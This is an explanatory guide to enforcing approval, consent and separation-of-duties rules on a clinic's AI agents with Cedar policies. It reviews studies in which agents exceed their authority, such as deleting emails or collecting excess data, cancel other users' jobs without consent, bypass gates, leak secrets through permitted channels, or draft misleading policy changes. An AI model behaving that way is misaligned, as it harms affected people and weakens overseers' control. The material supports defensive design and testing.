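In request 1, the supplier is on the list and £8,000 is below £10,000, so `pay-grant` applies. The amount is over £5,000, so the first exception to `pay-separation` fails. The practice manager is on the finance roster, but her name is in `entryControllers`, so the second exception fails too. The `forbid` rule therefore applies and overrides the grant. Request 2 differs only in the approver, whose name is not in `entryControllers`.

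When Cedar allows a payment, the reason it returns lists only the `permit` rule, so the log for request 2 would not show that the finance lead approved anything. The clinic needs a record of that approval, so the gateway has to log the facts it sends to Cedar as well as the answer.

When a `forbid` rule blocks a request, Cedar does not report whether any `permit` rule covered it. Suppose the agent proposes paying £12,500 for the treatment couch and nobody has approved it. The engine gives `pay-separation` as the reason for denial, so staff ask the finance lead, who approves. The engine then denies the payment again, with an empty list of reasons, because no `permit` rule covers £12,500. To avoid wasting her time, the gateway can first test the request against the `permit` rules alone and ask for approval only if one applies.

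Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so the gateway has to decide when to hold a request or refer it to someone. As written, `send-consent` blocks the assessment whether the patient refused or nobody asked her. The clinic can add a rule called `send-refused` that applies when the register lists a refusal. Cedar reports every `forbid` rule that applied, so the gateway can deny the request if `send-refused` is among them and hold it if `send-consent` is the only one.

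Telling an agent why an action was refused helps it recover. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that enforces rules on coding agents from inside the operating system. They tested it on 190 sequences of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. When the system gave reasons for its refusals, agents then complied after 86 of the 88 violations it detected, compared with 27 of 86 when it gave none. A language model judged the results. It also counted 18 harmless sequences as wrongly blocked when the system gave reasons, and one when it didn't.

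### When a fact is missing

The most dangerous mistake in the consent rule would be to leave out the `has` tests:

```
unless { context.consented.containsAll(context.affected) };
```

In request 3, the gateway sends no `consented` list because there is no consent to report. The shorter rule refers to that missing list, which causes an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so it skips `send-consent`. `send-grant` then allows the request, and the agent sends the file.

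Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse everything. Their decision is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but for the clinic, blocking a file does less harm than sending one without consent.

The `has` tests solve the problem because a missing list makes the exception false, so the `forbid` rule applies. One Cloud Please, a practitioner's blog, recommends this pattern and suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" that comes with errors. The clinic should do both, because overriding also covers rules whose author forgot the `has` tests.

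If the gateway omits the payee, Cedar skips the `permit` rule `pay-grant` and denies the payment. Skipping a `forbid` rule because a fact is missing can instead allow an action that the rule was meant to block, so reviewers should check the `forbid` rules most carefully.

The `has` tests do not reject a list that is present but empty. An empty `affected` list would otherwise count as everyone's consent, so the policy has a line requiring it to include the patient. An empty `entryControllers` list would let any approver pass the separation test, so the gateway must omit the list when the register has no entry for an agent.

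### Who vouches for each fact

The engine can't check whether a fact is true, so the clinic has to control where each fact comes from. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which covers Cedar rules for agents' tool calls, explains that conditions can read the call's parameters through the context. The agent writes those parameters, so `consented` must not be one of them.

Zhu and Wang distinguish four kinds of evidence: evidence that a protocol authenticates, statements from a separately registered signer, facts that the checker reads from an authoritative source, and evidence that is unavailable. A description in ordinary language never makes unavailable evidence count as authenticated. At the clinic, the finance lead's signed approval comes from a registered signer, and the gateway can read the file's version itself. If the agent writes "the patient is happy with this", evidence of the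 patient's consent is still unavailable.

| Fact | Who or what vouches for it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting | The gateway, from the agent's credential | Deny |
| Payee and amount | The gateway's stored copy of the payment | Deny |
| Suppliers on the approved list | Finance staff | Deny |
| Who entered the payment | The gateway's log | Hold |
| Who controls that account | The register of controlling parties | Hold |
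| Who approved | The approver's signed decision | Refer to an eligible approver |
| Earlier payments | The payment ledger | Require approval |
| Document version and class | The records system | Hold |
| Who is affected | Records staff, for this version of the document | Refer to the records lead |
| Who has consented | The consent register | Hold while staff ask |

Cedar evaluates each request using only the data sent with it, so the gateway has to keep each invoice's history and send the relevant part with every request. If that history is incomplete, a correct rule can still produce the wrong decision.

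Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects, and 16% of them depended on more than one event. For example, one policy allows an agent to save its code only if tests have passed since the last edit. ActPlane records the history needed to check such policies by labelling programs and files as an agent uses them, whereas a clinic using Cedar has to build its own way to record that history.

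The affected people may be unknown until someone reads the document. A program can find the key-safe code if the code has its own field, but the therapist mentioned the son's slipped disc in a sentence, where a program may miss it. *Subjects, Not Authors* tests a filter that removes protected fields from trade documents before a model sees them. The filter kept the protected values out in all 105 cases where they were in named fields, but missed them in all seven harder cases, where a value appeared elsewhere, such as in free text or a scan.

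Software can suggest names for the affected list, but finding none does not prove that nobody is affected. The therapist or records staff should confirm the list when the therapist signs the assessment, so that the agent can send the assessment later without waiting for this check. Any edit should cancel the confirmation. Emails that the agent writes freely are harder to handle because their content is new each time. For routine messages, the clinic can give the agent a template with fixed fields, and the gateway can hold any other outgoing message until someone has read it.

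### Keeping totals for each controlling party

The practice manager can avoid the £5,000 threshold in `pay-separation` by splitting a payment. If she wants to pay £8,000 without approval, she can have the supplier send two invoices for £4,000 each. Both payments are below the threshold, so the engine allows them.

Keeping a running total for each account would not be enough, because she could tell two agents to make one payment each. The total has to follow the party who controls them:

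total(*p*) = the proposed payment + every payment in the past 30 days that an account controlled by *p* entered and no second party approved

If an agent has several controlling parties, the gateway works out a total for each and sends the highest.

| Payment | Entered by | Amount | Total for that account | Total for the practice manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Administrative agent | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
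| Second | Sub-agent | £4,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 |

Only the last column passes £5,000. To use it, the clinic replaces the first exception in `pay-separation`:

```
unless { context has partyTotal && context.partyTotal <= 5000 }
```

If the ledger is down and the gateway cannot send a total, this exception is false and even a small payment needs approval. This is inconvenient, but it stops anyone from using a ledger outage to avoid approval.

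Payments that a second party approves do not count towards the total, because the limit covers only what one party can spend alone. A manager who pays £150 of small invoices on each of 22 working days reaches £3,300 and never needs approval. The 30-day period should roll forward continuously. If the total restarted each calendar month, she could pay £4,000 on 31 March and another £4,000 on 1 April.

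The idea of a shared total comes from Zhu and Wang, although they apply it to what an agent acquires and not to money. They define an authority domain for each grant Γ:

ρ(Γ) = ⟨issuer, control root, policy epoch⟩

The control root is the party ultimately in control, once the system has resolved any aliases. The policy epoch is the period during which one version of the policy is in force. Grants that match in all three parts share one set of limits, so a new grant does not bring a new allowance. In the paper's example, the policy allows one active sub-agent. If an agent already has one under its first grant and tries to start another under a second grant, the system refuses because the shared count would rise to two.

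They prove under stated assumptions that splitting a plan does not help an agent evade the limits, whether it divides the plan into more orders, uses other account names or spreads the work among sub-agents under the same control. Some of the pieces may go ahead, but the system rejects the first one that would cross a limit.

The clinic has to change this scheme in two ways before using it for money. Zhu and Wang can start a new count with a new policy epoch because they first disable everything the agent acquired under the old one. The clinic cannot disable a payment that has gone out, so it must carry its totals over when it edits the policy. Zhu and Wang also use a separate domain for each issuer. If the practice manager held grants from both the finance lead and the clinic's owner, she could have two allowances, so the clinic should add up her payments under both grants.

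### Rules that nobody can satisfy

Each added condition can make a payment safer but also harder to complete. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) uses "denial of service", the term for an attack that makes a system unusable, to describe a workflow that nobody can carry out. Here the cause is the organisation's own rules.

*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) studies whether an organisation can assign its staff to every step of a task without breaking a rule. Suppose the clinic requires three different people to enter, approve and release a large payment, and only people on the finance roster may approve or release it. The roster contains only the practice manager and the finance lead. The practice manager controls the agent that enters the payment, which leaves only the finance lead for the other two steps. She may not take both, so the payment cannot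 go out even when everyone is at work.

Staff can follow a workable set of rules and still be unable to finish a task. Suppose the bookkeeper and the finance lead may both approve invoices, but only the finance lead may release payments, and nobody may do both for the same invoice. If the finance lead opens an invoice first and approves it, nobody is left who may release the payment. The gateway can prevent this by checking, before each step, that the remaining staff could finish the task. In this case, it would send the invoice to the bookkeeper for approval.

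Wang and Li prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also show that it becomes manageable when there are few steps and each rule requires only that two steps have the same performer or different ones. Assigning three steps among a clinic's 12 staff gives 12³ = 1,728 possibilities, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Rules about relationships make the general problem harder, but they may be necessary. Wang and Li point out that two close relatives are more likely to collude, so requiring two different people may not be enough. If the bookkeeper is married to the practice manager, the clinic may want to bar the manager from approving the bookkeeper's payments, which leaves one fewer approver for them.

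Absence is a more common reason for a blocked payment. Suppose three steps need three different people, any eligible member of staff can take any step, and each is absent on 10% of days, independently of the others. With three eligible staff, the chance that at least one is away is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With four, the payment is blocked only if two or more are away:

1 − (0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1) ≈ 5%

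With five, the chance is about 0.9%. Over 250 working days, the clinic could not complete a payment on about 68 days with three eligible staff, 13 with four and two with five. The real figures would probably be worse, because flu and school holidays keep several people away at once. Adding another agent under the practice manager's control would not help, because its steps count as hers.

Wang and Li also distinguish between people who are away before the task starts, people who leave partway through and don't return, and people who leave and come back. If one person enters a payment on Friday and another releases it on Monday, any of these absences can happen. Before publishing a rule, the clinic should therefore check that it can still finish a payment if one person leaves after the first step.

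Adding staff cannot solve the same problem with consent, because nobody else can consent for a patient who has the capacity to decide but does not answer the phone.

### Overriding a rule in an emergency

Suppose that on a Saturday the clinic's oxygen supplier refuses to deliver until it receives £6,000. The practice manager is at work, but the finance lead is on a flight. The clinic should first try an on-call approver, perhaps at its outside accountants, since that would satisfy the ordinary rule. If nobody answers, the clinic needs an override.

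In Cedar, an extra `permit` rule can't provide one, because the `forbid` rule would still win. The exception has to go inside `pay-separation`:

```
unless {
  context has overrideBy && context has overrideEnds &&
  context has now &&
  context.overrideBy in Role::"duty-managers" &&
  context.now < context.overrideEnds
}
```

The grant still applies, so even a duty manager can't use the override to pay an unlisted supplier or spend more than £10,000. The gateway should limit each override to one payment, end it after a few hours and alert the finance lead immediately. She should check the payment against the original invoice and the supplier's bank details on the next working day. Until she does, the gateway should block a second override. A dishonest manager could then take at most £10,000 before someone else reviewed the payment.

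If the clinic has only three eligible people and uses the override on all 68 blocked days, one-person payments have become routine. Training a fourth approver would be safer than making the override easier to use.

The clinic can choose to risk its own money for an afternoon, but no duty manager has the authority to override a patient's consent and give up her control over her information. A review on Monday also helps less after a consent override, because the clinic may be able to recover a payment but can't undo the disclosure of a file.

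Some disclosures do have to go ahead without consent. If paramedics find the patient unconscious and ask how to move her safely, the law may let the clinic tell them. Like a best-interests decision, this needs its own route in the policy, with these conditions:

- a clinician confirms that she cannot answer
- the recipient is an emergency service
- the gateway sends only what the crew needs
- the log records the legal ground and states that she did not consent
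- someone tells her as soon as she can understand

This route is unavailable while she is awake and able to decide, however urgent the equipment supplier considers its order. The clinic should also keep `overrideBy` out of `send-consent`, or a duty manager's permission to pay for oxygen could also authorise the release of a file.

### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can edit `pay-separation` on their own can raise the threshold and then pay an invoice without a second party. The clinic should therefore require two people for any change that relaxes a rule.

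An agent may be useful for drafting rules, but *Subjects, Not Authors* argues that it should never put them into force. The paper defines the author of a policy as whoever makes it binding, even if someone else wrote the text. In its design, an agent submits a draft as a list of changes to the current policy, and a person approves it. The approval covers only that exact draft, just as the finance lead's approval covers only one payment. The agent has no access to the system that publishes policies.

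This prevents an agent from changing the rules directly, but it can still write a misleading draft, which a tired person may approve. The agent might do this without malice if it reads a supplier's record in which someone has hidden an instruction and copies the result into its draft.

Someone can change what a policy allows without editing its rules, and this may be the easiest kind of change to miss. The clinic's `send-grant` covers everything in the class `mobility-assessments`, so if someone moves psychiatric reports into that class, the grant covers them too. Adding a company to `contracted-suppliers` or a friend to `finance-roster` works the same way.

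The paper measures this effect in a simulated agreement for sharing trade documents. The researchers made 90 separate changes and compared the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. Six of the changes only moved a data field to a less protected class. All six altered what the policy allowed, but a checker that looked only for changes in the policy's text missed them all. Moving a single field from the most protected class to the least protected allowed 80 requests that the policy had previously denied.

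Checking the text was also unreliable when the checker's instructions were too narrow. Of the 84 changes to the text, 69 had a real effect, and a checker that followed the literal wording of its conditions missed 33 of those 69. A broader version, which treated any relaxation as suspicious, missed none but flagged all 15 changes that had no effect. The researchers chose the changes to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such changes occur. They also counted a flagged change as sent for review, without testing whether a person would catch it.

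The clinic should accept the false alarms, because it will probably change its policy a few times a month at most. It should apply the same two-person check to changes to roles, supplier groups, record classes and the register of controlling parties. Before approving a change, the reviewers can run last month's requests through the old and new versions and look at every decision that differs. They would notice if a psychiatric report had become easier to send, but only if someone had tried to send one that month, so they should add a few invented requests for cases that have not come up.

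### Letting teams add local rules

The records team may want stricter rules than the rest of the clinic, for example to stop the agent from sending any file after six in the evening. Zheng and colleagues offer a way to allow this without letting the team weaken anything. They arrange rules in a hierarchy of domains, where each domain *D* is a group of running programs that follow the same policy:

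policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

A domain inherits every rule from its parent. It can add its own rules and later lift them, but it cannot remove, disable or weaken the inherited ones. The operating system checks each added rule in a part that the agent cannot alter.

Cedar's `forbid` rules suit this arrangement because a new one can only block more requests. The clinic can let the records team add them, while sending new `permit` rules and all edits to existing rules to central review. The team should still check that staff can finish their work under the stricter rules.

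The facts that rules depend on need the same protection as the rules themselves. An inherited rule may have an exception, such as `send-consent`, which allows a file to be sent once everyone affected has agreed. If the records team's agent could add names to `consented`, it could satisfy the exception without changing the rule. ActPlane's checker rejects local additions that would create the evidence an inherited exception requires.

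ActPlane and *Subjects, Not Authors* disagree about how much agents may write. ActPlane lets an agent add restrictions on itself while it works. It also treats agent-written rules as higher authority if someone loads them before the working agent starts. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, these preloaded rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. That is a substantial benefit, but a badly written rule would bind every agent below it.

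The clinic can combine the two approaches by asking what happens if the agent's rule is wrong. If the paying agent temporarily limits itself to £2,000 per payment, the worst result is some unnecessary delay, so the limit needs nobody's approval. A rule that other agents will inherit, or that staff will rely on to protect patients, should go to the same two reviewers as any other change to the policy.

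## Testing whether the conditions hold in use

Two reviewers can confirm that a rule matches what the clinic intended, but they can't tell from its text whether the gateway sends it the right facts or whether the agent has another route to the mail server. To check, the clinic has to run the policy on a copy of its systems, with a test ledger and a test mailbox, and see what arrives in them.

Running the software matters because faults can look like correct behaviour. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing describes a tested system of this kind. Jing found four faults in it by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. One fault made the software refuse requests it should have considered, which looked like extra caution. Another let an agent reuse an old approval, and the log entry looked ordinary.

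### Test cases

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent always responds the same way to both scenarios in a pair, that feature isn't affecting its decisions. The clinic can build its tests in the same way, starting from one payment and one disclosure that should go through.

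In the base payment, the practice manager's agent enters the £8,000 invoice from a listed supplier and the finance lead approves it. In the base disclosure, the agent proposes sending the shortened assessment to Harbour Mobility. Staff have confirmed who is affected, the records lead has approved, and the patient has consented.

| Group | Change to the base case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass | None (payment) | One ledger line for £8,000 |
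| Must pass | The invoice is for £400, the manager's 30-day total is low and nobody has approved | One ledger line for £400 |
| Must pass | None (disclosure) | One copy reaches Harbour Mobility |
| Must be refused | The practice manager approves the payment instead of the finance lead | No payment |
| Must be refused | The supplier's bank account changes after the approval | No payment |
| Must be refused | The agent submits the paid invoice again with the same approval | Still one ledger line |
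| Must be refused | The patient refuses | No copy sent |
| Must be refused | The patient withdraws a minute before release | No copy sent |
| Must be refused | The agent attaches the full assessment | No copy sent |
| Must be refused | The patient refuses and a duty manager uses the payment override | No copy sent |
| Evidence missing | Nobody has approved the payment | Referred to the finance lead |
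| Evidence missing | The register doesn't show who controls the agent | Held |
| Evidence missing | The consent register is offline | Held |
| Evidence missing | The list of affected people is empty | Referred to the records lead |
| Evidence missing | The bank's reply is lost | No retry until staff have checked with the bank |

For each case with missing evidence, the tester should then supply the evidence and check that the work resumes. Without this check, a gateway that holds requests forever would pass the test.

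The finance lead and the records lead should each write down the expected results before anyone runs the tests. Three computer science students who labelled the scenarios in *DelegationBench* agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They agreed less, at 0.44, on which of four responses was right. If the clinic's two leads disagree about a case, the policy is probably unclear.

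Each rule also needs a test whose result depends on that rule alone. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, deleted one check at a time from copies of a security program and ran the whole test set on each copy. Several deletions let no more attacks through, but narrower tests showed that the deleted checks mattered. The clinic can delete `send-consent` from a copy of its policy and rerun its tests. If they all still pass, none of them was testing the consent rule.

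A crash should not count as a successful refusal. Liu scores timeouts, errors and failed preparations as inconclusive. In one set-up that declined every approval, the first legitimate action never happened, so the test of repeating it couldn't begin. If the clinic's agent crashes before it submits the invoice a second time, the run hasn't tested whether the approval can be used only once.

### Five measures for the live policy

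Once the policy is live, the clinic can follow five measures each month.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pattern that signals failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | Effects that lacked a required condition, divided by all effects | Any at all, especially an effect with no decision in the gateway's log |
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate requests that the policy refused, divided by all legitimate requests | A rise after a rule change, or a cluster around one supplier or group of patients |
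| Waiting time | Median and slowest tenth, from proposal to final decision, for each person or system awaited | A growing slowest tenth, or approvals that arrive within seconds |
| Requests approved without change | Requests approved with no edit or question, divided by all requests the approver decided | A share near 100% while the approver misses planted errors |
| Overrides | Overrides, divided by payments that need a second party | The same person or reason recurring, or overrides that nobody reviewed |

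The count of unauthorised effects has to start from the ledger and the mail server, because the gateway has no record of anything that bypassed it. If the March ledger shows 212 payments by the agent but the gateway admitted only 209, three payments need explaining, even if all the invoices are genuine.

Wrongful refusals are harder to find because staff often give up without complaining. Someone should review a sample of refused requests each month and ask staff which jobs they finished by hand. Refusals by patients don't count as wrongful, and requests still awaiting an answer should be counted under waiting time.

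A high share of requests approved without change may only mean that most requests are sound. The clinic can test whether the finance lead is checking them by planting false invoices that the gateway will never pay. She should know that the clinic does this, but not when. If she approves 98% of requests and catches 18 of 20 planted invoices, the check is working. If she catches only four, prompt fatigue is a likely cause.

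The clinic should also watch how often patients agree. If several hundred in a row say yes, staff may not be recording refusals, or patients may feel unable to refuse.

No single measure is enough, because a gateway that refuses every request causes no unauthorised effects but also completes no tasks. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, therefore report the share of runs in which an agent both finishes the task and stays within its limits. When they split one model's work between a planner and an executor, the share of runs that crossed a limit fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed within limits also fell, from 94% to 23%. The clinic should likewise report how many legitimate requests finished with every condition met.

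### A measured test of separated roles

Jing's evaluation, a September 2026 preprint, tests a gateway of this general design. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor rechecks the approval before carrying it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The 313 test cases consist of 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the rules, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults.

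Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system. Five of these variants allow a direct comparison of the bypass attempts. The comparison excludes five attempts that could not have run on any system.

| Variant | Bypass attempts that succeeded, out of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks commands against rules | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
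| The same, with a check that the approved file is unchanged | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, not from separating the roles. A sandbox limits what a program can change, even if the gate approves a harmful action. The drop from 43.6% to 30.8% followed several changes made at once, so the results don't show how much separation contributed. The clinic's nearest equivalent to the sandbox is to give the agent no bank credentials or mail account of its own, so that a mistaken decision at the gate can do less harm.

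With the check for unchanged files, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3% without it. The check made no difference to the bypass attempts, so a tester who looked only at the table above might have removed it.

The final system wrongly refused six of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). The first count was 11, but Jing found that five of those refusals came from an error in the model of the sandbox. The gate refused none of the 54. The remaining six refusals happened because the gate allowed work in places where the sandbox did not. The clinic could create the same mismatch by approving a supplier that is not on its bank's payment list.

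The 7.7% also comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran a relevant subset on the real sandbox, five of 66 usable attempts took effect. That rate (7.6%) is close to the modelled one, but none of those five attempts was among the five the model had predicted.

For comparison, Jing gave three language models a written instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, with no gate to enforce it. The models permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations (78.1%). This count is harsh because it treats a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would confirm its own request. Five repeats of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, so any clinic test that involves a live model needs several runs.

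The main results rely on the same assumption, so no person ever approved or refused anything. The experiment shows how well software components restrain a hijacked agent, but not whether a second party would catch a dishonest manager. Jing, the sole author, tested on one Windows computer and has submitted the paper to the IEEE, an engineering society, but no peer review has been published so far.

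### Which condition each benchmark tests

Two large benchmarks test whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing blocks them. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In a typical case, a user asks which emails she could delete and the agent deletes some of them. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

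The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and 19.1% of completed runs, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. Greater reasoning effort made almost no difference. In 87 matched pairs, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as an ambiguous request, than under malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). The clinic's tests should therefore include confusing invoices as well as fraudulent ones.

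Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The user was a simulation that always knew its own limits, and Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone concludes that consulting the user caused the lower rate.

Cao and colleagues report much higher rates. Professional norms and the rules of a simulated workplace set the agent's limits, and each of the 648 tasks offers both a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside those limits. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs, and the models that completed the most tasks crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of their runs. The most common fault was collecting more data than the task needed.

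The shortcuts explain at least part of the gap between the two benchmarks, and neither benchmark estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues observed at least one successful run that stayed within limits on 86% of the tasks they analysed, so the agents usually had an alternative to overstepping. However, a person who audited 20 of the tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them, so some of the recorded violations may have been hard to avoid.

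Liu tests the controls around the agent and treats grants and approvals as separate requirements, so neither can replace the other. The tests run 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate jobs using the Model Context Protocol.

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Basic checks, every approval prompt accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
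| Basic checks, every high-risk prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Full checks, in either of two separate programs | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The perfect score shows only that both programs enforce the rules that Liu wrote the attacks to test. In further tests, both programs let an agent read a secret and then copy it as ordinary text to a permitted destination. The clinic should test for this kind of disclosure by adding a case in which the agent reads the full assessment and pastes the sentence about the patient's falls into a delivery query to Harbour Mobility. The gateway should hold that message until someone has read it.

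In Liu's tests, an approval is a valid record from a trusted channel. Liu says that such a record does not prove that a person reviewed the action. The tests also do not check whether the approver is independent of the requester.

| Study | Owner's limits | Second party's approval | Affected person's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | Yes, as fixed rules | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
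| Cao and colleagues | Yes, many of them implied | No | No |
| Liu | Yes | Only that a valid approval exists | No |

### The missing study of affected people's consent

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured an affected-party consent condition in a deployed agent. The closest work is Vasudevan and colleagues' simulated patient cases, in which most permission breaches concerned the patient's consent. But in those cases the agent works for the patient, so the benchmark provides little evidence about someone like the clinic's patient, whose file would be sent by another party's agent.

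*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines effects on other people. In the study, simulated researchers each had one agent and shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per session, and Claude Opus 5 never did. No rule required the other users' consent. Sonnet 5 also judged whether they had consented, including in the sessions where it ran the agents.

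Sessions with this interference usually produced more valuable work in total than sessions of the same scenario without it. A manager who judged the agents by output alone would therefore have favoured those that overrode other users. The same paper simulates a clinic where agents move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. A run succeeds if the agents rebook the displaced patient, whether or not she agreed.

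Other work addresses related questions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that helping one user reduced a bystander's ability to act in 27% to 96% of simple simulated worlds, depending on the set-up. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents follow their own user's consent rules, and *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a consent check for teams of robots.

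An experiment to fill the gap could involve a dozen clinics whose agents already send assessments on the clinic's permission alone, where the law allows it. Each clinic would switch on the consent condition at a randomly chosen date, so that all of them supplied results from before and after. An interviewer who did not know which rule applied would ring every patient whose file an agent had proposed to send, including those whose files stayed put. The researchers would record:

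- disclosures that the patient had not wanted
- disclosures that she had wanted but that never happened
- whether she could say who had her file, and whether she had felt free to refuse
- days until the equipment arrived, and staff minutes per request

If the condition cut unwanted disclosures from 20% of proposals to 5%, about 73 patients under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2% would take about 585 patients under each rule. In practice, both tests would need more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar experiences. A further period with notice and a right to object would show whether that lighter protection works nearly as well.

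*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared standing policies with approving each action in a study of 113 people. It assigned people to groups at random at first, then recruited more for one group only, which weakens the comparison. It also had no formal ethics review. A study of real patients would need one, partly because a patient may learn from the interviewer's call that her file has gone.

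### An auditor's checklist

An auditor can check the whole arrangement by reconstructing one payment and one disclosure without asking anyone what happened. She should choose the payment from the ledger and the disclosure from the mail server, because the gateway's log would omit anything that bypassed the gateway.

The log may be incomplete. Jing's log lost 9.7% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.3% when eight did. Locking the file reduced the loss to zero. Successful actions may also leave less evidence than refusals. One of Liu's two full programs kept sufficient evidence for all 18 attacks but for only 21 of the 25 legitimate jobs.

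| Question | The £8,000 payment | The mobility assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What took effect? | Ledger line with payee, account, amount and time | Sent message with every recipient, including blind copies, and the attachment |
| 2. Which decision admitted it? | One earlier "allow" for this invoice | One earlier "allow" for this message |
| 3. Which grant covered it? | Supplier, limits and dates on that day | Recipient, record class and dates on that day |
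| 4. Who asked, and who controlled the agent? | Work order and register of controlling parties | The same |
| 5. Who approved? | The finance lead, who does not control the account that entered the payment | The records lead |
| 6. Who was affected, and what did they answer? | The finance rules require no consent | Confirmed list, with a consent for each person and the name of whoever recorded it |
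| 7. Did the evidence cover this exact effect? | Digests of the approved and posted payments match | Digests of the consented, approved and sent versions match |
| 8. Was the evidence still in force and unused? | No cancellation or earlier use | No withdrawal, expiry or earlier use |
| 9. Does the policy give the same answer again? | Rerun that day's policy on the stored facts | The same |
| 10. Is the log complete? | No gaps in the entry numbers | The same |
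| 11. What happened afterwards? | Any override has a review | The log shows any later withdrawal and what staff told the patient |

The auditor marks each answer as supported, contradicted or missing. The answer to question 6 is missing if the register has no entry, even if the receptionist clearly remembers the patient saying yes. The clinic should then ring the patient, tell her what it sent and to whom, and record what she says under the date of the call.
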